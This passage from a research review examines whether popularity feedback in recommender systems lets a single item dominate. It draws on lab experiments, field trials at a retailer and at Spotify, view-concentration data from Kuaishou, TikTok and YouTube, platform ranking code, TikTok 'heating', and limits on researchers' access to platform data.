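The closest these experiments come to winner-take-all virality is an average share of 50% for the top story out of ten. The winner was also unpredictable, as each of the four popularity-ranked worlds had a different one. In two of them, it was the first story that anyone recommended. When stories were ranked by quality and the bars were visible, only two stories, of similar quality, came first across the four worlds.

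The numbers are small, though. Each world had about 100 participants and probably around 40 recommendations, so the 50% is about 20 people. The test also favours quality ranking in one respect. Abeliuk and colleagues estimated quality from the combined data of all 16 worlds and used the same order everywhere, which would make the worlds more alike even if the order were wrong. As they acknowledge, a real platform would have to estimate quality from its own single history.

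Popularity seems to matter less when people have time to try everything. A similar experiment by Antenore and colleagues found no effect of visible popularity. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (Epstein, Groh and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to the experiment's design, which offered only ten songs in a supervised laboratory where participants could listen to them all. Abeliuk and colleagues also offered ten items, but each person could read only one. The limit on how much people try seems to matter more than the size of the catalogue.

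### Local trends

If a different item becomes the favourite in each market, strong popularity feedback may reduce variety within each market while increasing it across all markets. Epstein and colleagues investigated this with AI-generated pictures of hybrid animals, which nobody could have seen before. They divided 549 voters among 16 worlds. In half of these, participants could see how many votes each picture had, and pictures with more votes appeared larger. Participants could also create new animals.

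Showing votes raised the Gini coefficient by about 0.08 and made the winners less predictable, as in the Music Lab. The list version of the site ranked pictures by votes whether or not it showed the totals, so the extra inequality there came from the visible totals rather than the order.

People's tastes also diverged between worlds. In most worlds without visible votes, people favoured animals with a head, eyes and dog-like features, while in several worlds with visible votes they came to favour underwater creatures with no eyes, nose or head. Epstein and colleagues report that visible votes increased both the differences between worlds and the variety of animals that received votes within each world.

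The evidence for more distinct local trends is fairly weak. The difference between worlds is statistically significant on the main measure (p = 0.03), borderline on a second (p = 0.053) and not significant on a third (p = 0.61). In the list version alone, all three measures show an effect. Each world had only about 34 voters, partly because Epstein and colleagues stopped collecting data earlier than planned.

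In a larger experiment, Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues found the opposite effect on variety within a market (*Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*). They recruited 1,008 people and created 128 separate markets for small black-and-white pixel drawings. Each participant saw up to 12 recent drawings, chose one to modify, and added the result to the market. In half of the markets, participants could see how often others had chosen each drawing.

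Showing popularity raised the Gini coefficient from 0.61 to 0.69 and made the drawings in a market more alike on all three measures of diversity. Gautheron and colleagues estimate that participants chose a drawing for its popularity about 26% of the time when popularity was visible. When it was hidden, only 5% of choices fitted that pattern. The additional popularity-based choices mostly replaced ones that looked random, so popularity mainly displaced exploration. Choices based on the drawings themselves fell only from 49% to 45%.

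The two experiments probably had different results because participants created new items in different ways. Gautheron and colleagues' participants had to build on the drawing they chose, so a popular drawing soon had many close variants. Epstein and colleagues' participants voted on one page and created animals on another. In both experiments, participants couldn't see the other markets. A global platform with one popularity count for everybody lacks this separation, so local trends are less likely to develop there unless its recommender creates separate audiences.

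### Field experiments on real recommenders

Two large field experiments tested personalised recommendations on real services, whereas none of the experiments described above used a recommender that learned each person's tastes.

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, by Lee and Hosanagar, reports a randomised experiment at a large North American online retailer, covering 82,290 products and more than 1.1 million users. It compared shopping without recommendations to shopping with collaborative filters, the "customers who bought this also bought" type of recommender. In a wide range of product categories, the filters made total sales more concentrated. Filters based on purchases had a larger effect than filters based on views.

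Recommendations helped individual shoppers explore and buy more products, but tended to send many of them to the same ones, according to Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the research. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, a theoretical paper, shows that both can happen at once. Suppose 100 shoppers each buy a different product, and a recommender then persuades all of them to buy the same additional item. Every shopper now has two products instead of one, but the recommended item has half of all sales.

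The second experiment produced the reverse pattern. Holtz and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, tested podcast recommendations on about 900,000 Spotify users in 17 countries. One recommender showed users the most popular podcasts in their demographic group, and the other chose podcasts based on each user's music history. The recommendations appeared on a shelf near the top of the app's home page.

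Personalisation increased podcast streams by 28.90%. It reduced the average diversity of each user's streams by 11.51% but increased diversity across all users by 5.96%. People received podcasts closer to their own interests, so each person heard a narrower range, and their listening differed more from other users'.

| Experiment | Comparison | Variety for one user | Concentration across all users |
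| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lee and Hosanagar | Collaborative filter against no recommendations | Can increase | Higher |
| Holtz and colleagues | Personalised against popular podcasts | Lower | Lower |

The two results are compatible because the studies used different baselines. Shoppers without recommendations already chose varied products, and the filters pulled them towards shared ones. Spotify users in the control group were already getting popular podcasts, and personalisation made users' listening less alike. A personalised recommender can therefore concentrate demand more than having no recommender does, but less than a popularity ranking does.

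The Spotify experiment also comes closest here to lowering the popularity weight in Davidson and Ye's model, and its effect goes in the same direction. It doesn't test for a threshold, because it compares only two kinds of recommendation. The 6% rise in overall diversity also doesn't show what share of the audience the top podcast had in either group.

Because both experiments assigned users at random, they establish that changing recommendations changes what people consume. But randomly assigning individual users does not measure a feedback loop well. If people in both groups use the same service, an item that succeeds in one group can become more popular in the other, and a recommender may learn from everyone's choices. The comparison can then miss effects that would appear only if the whole platform changed. The Music Lab avoided this by keeping each world's counts separate.

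These experiments were also all shorter than the 24 months that Barlacchi and colleagues simulated. A direct test of a takeover would need many separate groups of users, each with its own recommender that learns only from that group over months. D'Ignazi and colleagues' news experiment let choices feed back into the ranking, but it personalised only by political camp, and each participant chose just one article.

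## Evidence from deployed platforms

On the short-video platforms that researchers have measured, a tiny fraction of videos gets most of the views. But there is no sign that any single video fills nearly every feed, as the winning item does in Davidson and Ye's simulation.

### How unequal views are

One of the largest datasets comes from Kuaishou. In *Shorter Is Different*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 248 million videos that users uploaded to Kuaishou between 29 July and 12 August 2024, and counted each video's views over its first seven days. They did the same for Bilibili, a Chinese platform for longer videos.

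| Measure | Kuaishou | Bilibili |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Videos | 248 million | 4.7 million |
| Views going to the top 0.01% of videos | 22.7% | 6.8% |
| Views going to the top 0.1% | 58.8% | 28.9% |
| Views going to the bottom 80% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.977 | 0.959 |
| Average share of one video in the top 0.01% | 0.0009% | 0.014% |

Kuaishou is more unequal than Bilibili on every measure except the last, which follows from the first two rows. The top 0.01% is about 25,000 videos on Kuaishou and only 470 on Bilibili, so a leading video on Bilibili has about 16 times as large a share of its platform's views.

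Chen and colleagues don't report how many views the top video had, but their figures imply that even a video everyone watched once would have a small share of all views. Nearly 7,000 Kuaishou videos passed 5 million views each, for a total of well over 30 billion. They all belong to the top 0.01%, so the whole dataset must contain at least 140 billion views. Kuaishou had more than 300 million daily users in 2023. Even if 400 million people each watched the same video once, it would have at most about 0.3% of the total.

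Davidson and Ye's recommender can show its winning item to the same user 200 times, because an item stands for all content with one stance. A user normally sees a real clip once, which limits the clip's share of views however popular it is. Reach, the fraction of users who see a clip, is a better test for a single clip. Neither TikTok nor Kuaishou publishes that figure for its top video. On Kuaishou, 5 million views correspond to at most 1.7% of the daily audience, and about 0.003% of videos got that many.

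Studies of other platforms also find heavy concentration:

- On TikTok, the top 1% of 80,682 videos had 76% of all plays and the top 10% had 93%, according to *#TulsaFlop* (2020), a case study of one political campaign.
- On YouTube, the top 0.1% of videos had about 26.7% of views in *Web Video in Numbers* (2017).
- In TikTok histories that 100 users donated, covering 2.65 million videos from November 2023 to September 2024, the top 20% had about 80% of views, as Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *SILC*, report.

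Masood and colleagues fit a power law to their data. Dasaratha and He's model predicts this kind of distribution, but many other processes also produce it. The fit is also loose, since the printed curve would give the top 20% only about 54% of views.

These percentages aren't directly comparable, because each study found its videos differently. The median video in *Web Video in Numbers* had 3,161 views. *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) samples YouTube by searching for randomly generated video IDs, and about two-thirds of the videos in its sample had fewer than 150 views. Some of the difference may reflect YouTube's growth since 2017, but crawling and keyword searches also tend to find popular videos. *WhichTok?* (2026) found that, for the same search terms, a commercial tool called Apify generally returned TikTok videos with more views and likes than TikTok's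 own research interface did.

Random samples avoid this bias but miss the biggest hits. A random sample of 10,000 Kuaishou videos would contain, on average, one from the top 0.01%, and would almost certainly not contain the most viewed video.

### What a high Gini coefficient says about a feed

*Into the Driver's Seat With Social Media Content Feeds* (Edelson, Haugen and McCoy, Knight First Amendment Institute, March 2025) compares the designs of five platforms' feeds. It cites an analysis of X that found Gini coefficients above 0.95, and infers that X favours content with broad appeal over content that suits individual users.

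A high Gini coefficient for views is weak evidence that one video dominates a platform. Suppose a platform has a million users and a million videos. It shows 10,000 of the videos to 1% of users each, a different 1% each time, and never shows the rest. The Gini coefficient is 0.99, yet no video reaches more than 1% of users, and the feeds could be highly personalised. A high coefficient can just mean that most uploads get few or no views. On Kuaishou, 36.1% of videos with at least one view had no more than ten.

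The coefficient can also measure different kinds of inequality. The X figures measure inequality between users' accounts. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), an audit of X during that year's US presidential election, uses it to measure how far a few accounts dominate one timeline. An account can dominate a timeline through many separate posts without any one of them going viral.

Guinaudeau, Rutherford and colleagues (2025), in *Political supply on TikTok*, also measure concentration among producers. They collected 3.6 billion US posts from October 2024 to October 2025 and found that a small elite of producers gets an extremely large share of attention. They also report that moderate political content does better than content at the extremes, as Davidson and Ye's model would predict. The advantage for moderate content could partly come from the method, which infers a video's position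 from who comments on it and assumes that people comment more on videos close to their own views. A video that drew comments from both left and right because it was popular would then look moderate, even if its content was not.

### How much feeds overlap

Panels of users give a better idea of reach than view counts do. In *What's Political on TikTok?*, Greenfield, Wang and colleagues had 366 US adults label videos in their own feeds between July and September 2023. The participants made 15,154 labels, about 41 each, covering 11,312 different videos. Videos seen by more than one participant accounted for 37% of the labels. That works out to about 1,800 shared videos, which reached an average of three participants, less than 1% of the panel.

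If one clip had been filling nearly every feed, as in the simulation after step 800, almost all participants would have seen it. But 41 videos are a small part of a summer's viewing, so a clip could have reached everyone at some point without appearing in the data.

Masood and colleagues' data cover far more viewing per person. Over six months, 77% of the videos appeared in only one of the 100 users' histories. Of the 23% that reached more than one user, just over half did so within 24 hours. Most users see only a fraction of the most popular videos, partly because popularity varies by location, and these videos change very quickly.

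When YouTube retired its Trending page in 2025, it said that a single list of viral videos could no longer capture what was trending as easily as it had in 2015, according to Jacapps' *The Power of the Algorithm*.

These findings suggest that deployed feeds have many winners at once, each reaching part of the audience and soon replaced by others. There is much less evidence on whether one topic or point of view can fill most feeds through many different clips, which is closer to what the simulation represents.

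### Platform features and their predicted effects

Platforms' documents and released code describe features that resemble the simulated ones, but rarely give enough detail to estimate their strength.

**Likes and watch time.** According to the Knight First Amendment Institute review, X's code in January 2024 added up predictions of ten user responses, each with its own weight. The two responses that concern time spent had a combined weight of about 10, while the other positive responses, such as liking, reposting and replying, had a combined weight of 102. X has since released newer code, so these weights may be out of date. YouTube predicts "valued watchtime", and TikTok also relies heavily on time spent.

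These predictions are for one user, so they resemble the personal-fit half of Davidson and Ye's score. Simulation and theory suggest that such predictions spread attention across more items when users' tastes differ.

**Popularity.** X's system includes a real-time record of which users interact with which posts, and Facebook's takes into account the engagement a post might get from others if the user reshares it. Chen and colleagues suggest that a recommender can predict interest in a video more accurately once many people have interacted with it, which favours videos that are already popular. All this should increase concentration, as a higher popularity weight would, but nobody outside the companies can work out a single number equivalent to ω.

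**Negative reactions.** In the same version of X's code, a predicted request to see less of a post has a weight of −74 and a predicted report has a weight of −369. A 1% chance of a report therefore lowers a post's score by 3.69 points. In Davidson and Ye's model, a dislike counts the same as no response. Penalising dislikes would lower the scores of items that some users love and others dislike, so an extreme item should be less likely to win and a mild one more likely.

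**Tests on small audiences.** TikTok regularly shows users content outside their known interests, and sometimes makes sure that a creator gets a minimum number of views. This exploration gives late arrivals a chance. But if TikTok promotes only videos that pass an early test, as Boeker and Urman hypothesise, the size of the test determines how much luck matters. Suppose a video needs likes from 12% of its test audience. A video that 10% of people like would still pass about 30% of the time with 100 viewers, but only about 2% of the time with 1,000. Small tests therefore make the winners less predictable, even if they don't increase concentration.

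TikTok replaces videos that are too similar to their neighbours in the feed, and other platforms avoid showing several posts by one creator in a row. These rules prevent a feed from repeating one item for 200 steps. They don't stop a clip from reaching everybody once, and they might not stop a point of view from spreading through videos by different creators on different topics.

**Age limits.** X favours posts that are recent or have had a recent interaction, and their useful life is a matter of hours. In YSocial, expiry replaces old winners with new ones, and the same should happen on X. YouTube and TikTok seem to give recency much less weight, which would let a lead last longer. Yet Masood and colleagues found rapid turnover on TikTok, so something else must end a hit's run there. One possibility is that a clip runs out of interested people who haven't seen it.

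Real feeds also update in batches. Masood and colleagues found that TikTok sends its app a list of about 30 videos at a time, and Instagram and YouTube send 10 to 15. A user's reaction to one video may therefore not affect the next few. Sidorova's results suggest that batching matters little in the long run if users respond independently.

### How engagement changes a feed

Recommendations account for 90% of what people watch on Kuaishou, according to Chen and colleagues. The share on TikTok is also about 90%, according to a Washington Post analysis of more than 1,100 users' histories, reported in iPhone in Canada's *Study Reveals TikTok Algorithm Fuels Compulsive Viewing* (2025).

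In a 2021 audit, Boeker and Urman found that following creators and watching videos for longer had the greatest influence on TikTok's recommendations. They used TikTok's website, but about two-thirds of traffic comes from mobile devices. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran automated accounts on the mobile app instead. They also copied one account's viewing history to several new accounts so they could compare different behaviour from the same starting point.

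In the first phase, an account searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 recommended videos, watching those on its topic and skipping the rest. A comparison account skipped everything.

| Topic | Share of feed after showing interest | Share of feed for the comparison account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% |
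| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% |

Personalisation was fast, but more than half of the videos were still classified as off topic, even though the accounts had skipped every such video. In Davidson and Ye's model at α = 14, a user with one established favourite gets something untried only about once in 37 steps. TikTok seems to mix in much more off-topic material, although a topic is far broader than one stance and should fill a feed more easily. For cooking, the gap is probably a little smaller than it looks, because the automated classifier missed about a fifth of cooking videos when checked against human labels.

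Kaplan and colleagues then tested how accounts could reverse this. In a trial with cooking, the topic made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it, and 4.75% for accounts that marked it "Not Interested". "Not Interested" worked better than skipping in ten of 15 further runs across the three topics, and the difference was not statistically significant in the other five.

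When accounts went back to watching the topic, it returned in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in five of 15 after "Not Interested". Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, a term that suggests TikTok had retained the old interest. But they compared these accounts with ones that kept rejecting the topic. A recommender with no memory of the earlier interest could produce the same difference by responding to the new viewing. A fresh account that started watching at the same time would have been a better comparison.

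Records from real users agree with the audits but are harder to interpret. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024), users with the most personalised feeds liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% for those with the least personalised. Their likes may have helped TikTok personalise the feed, or they may have liked more videos because the feed suited them.

Account experiments can show how a user's behaviour changes their own feed. A takeover also requires one user's engagement to change what strangers see, which these experiments don't measure. Kaplan and colleagues avoided liking, commenting and following to limit their effect on other people's recommendations.

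### Planted engagement and manual boosting

If early popularity sustains itself, someone could try to create it. The best causal evidence that this can work is still Salganik and Watts's music market experiment, which inverted the download counts.

Evidence from live feeds is more mixed. TikTok sells promotion to creators, but Masood and colleagues note that the most popular videos are typically not sponsored. X's 2024 code boosted paying subscribers' posts and replies. Platforms may also not count fake engagement in full, which is one possible reason most of the likes were missing from Mosnar and colleagues' data.

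Coordinated action by real users is hard to distinguish from genuine interest. *#TulsaFlop* examined a 2020 campaign in which TikTok users reserved seats at a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa without intending to go. About 30% of Tulsa-related videos had more than 1,000 plays, compared with 15% of the other videos in the dataset. The campaign may have supplied the recommender with early engagement, but the rally was also major news.

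Platforms can also choose a winner themselves. Leaked TikTok documents describe "heating", in which staff push selected videos into the For You feed until they reach a target number of views, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute review. A heated video may owe its early popularity to a decision that viewers can't see. Theory suggests that the boost would fade if popularity feedback is weak, but could decide which video wins if feedback is strong and the boost comes early. In Perra and Rocha's simulation, centrally promoting a tenth of posts converted almost everyone, but unlike heating, that promotion never stopped.

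TikTok could in principle use heating to measure the strength of the feedback. If it boosted randomly chosen videos and left similar ones alone, the difference in later views would show how much of an early lead lasts. But staff presumably choose videos they expect to do well, so the views of heated videos don't separate the effect of the boost from the appeal of the videos.

### Why observation can't identify the cause

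A video with 50 million views may be unusually good, concern something in the news, come from a creator with many followers, or have been lucky early on. These causes reinforce one another. For example, a news event increases interest in a video, and the recommender then shows it more widely.

The available evidence does little to distinguish between them. In *#TulsaFlop*, a video's plays correlated more strongly with its comments (0.58) and shares (0.52) than with its creator's follower count (0.48). The paper presents this as evidence of an engagement feedback loop, but more plays would produce more comments even if comments had no effect on recommendations. Guinaudeau and colleagues likewise conclude that follower counts on TikTok reflect attention without driving it, and that political viewing responds strongly to events.

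Chen and colleagues found that videos by the same creator vary more in popularity on Kuaishou than on Bilibili, and that little-known creators have a better chance of a hit on Kuaishou. This could happen if a past success barely helps a creator's next video get recommended, as with posts in YSocial. It could also happen if luck matters more on Kuaishou or if its creators' videos are more uneven. Chen and colleagues credit Kuaishou's recommender with making the platform fairer to creators, but the two platforms differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show that the recommender is the cause.

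The failures are even less informative than the hits. Short Kuaishou videos get likes on about 9% of views. If one video gets likes at that rate and another at twice that rate, and each is shown ten times, the better video has about a 14% chance of getting no likes and the ordinary one about 39%. Even the platform therefore has little idea which of its least viewed videos people would have enjoyed, and outside researchers know less because they can't see the rejected candidates.

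### What data researchers can get

Official research tools don't fill this gap. Zheng and colleagues describe one audit in which over 55% of the videos from TikTok's supposedly random research feed had been posted on a Saturday, and another in which view counts differed from those on the website. Platforms also commonly require researchers to get approval for each study and to submit their work before publication, which may discourage critical research.

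Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give researchers access to public data and, for vetted projects on systemic risks, to unpublished data. Access to unpublished data could in principle fill the gaps here, such as how many different users a video reached each day and how the recommender scored it. According to Zheng and colleagues, however, implementation has been uneven and it remains unclear how access will work in practice.

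Researchers can also work with a platform. Greenfield and colleagues note that studies of political content on Facebook and Instagram have often been collaborations with Meta, because the company restricts outside access. A platform can change its recommender for randomly chosen users, as in the Spotify experiment, but the company decides which experiments to run.

Independent sampling can at least measure the dominance of a point of view. In *Majority Rules*, Matsumoto, Coelho and colleagues (2026) labelled over 3,800 TikTok videos from representative samples on abortion and the Israel–Hamas conflict, and counted the videos and views on each side. Together, these counts can show whether a side dominates because it has more videos or because its videos get more views on average. A popularity feedback loop would produce the second pattern, but so would more appealing videos.
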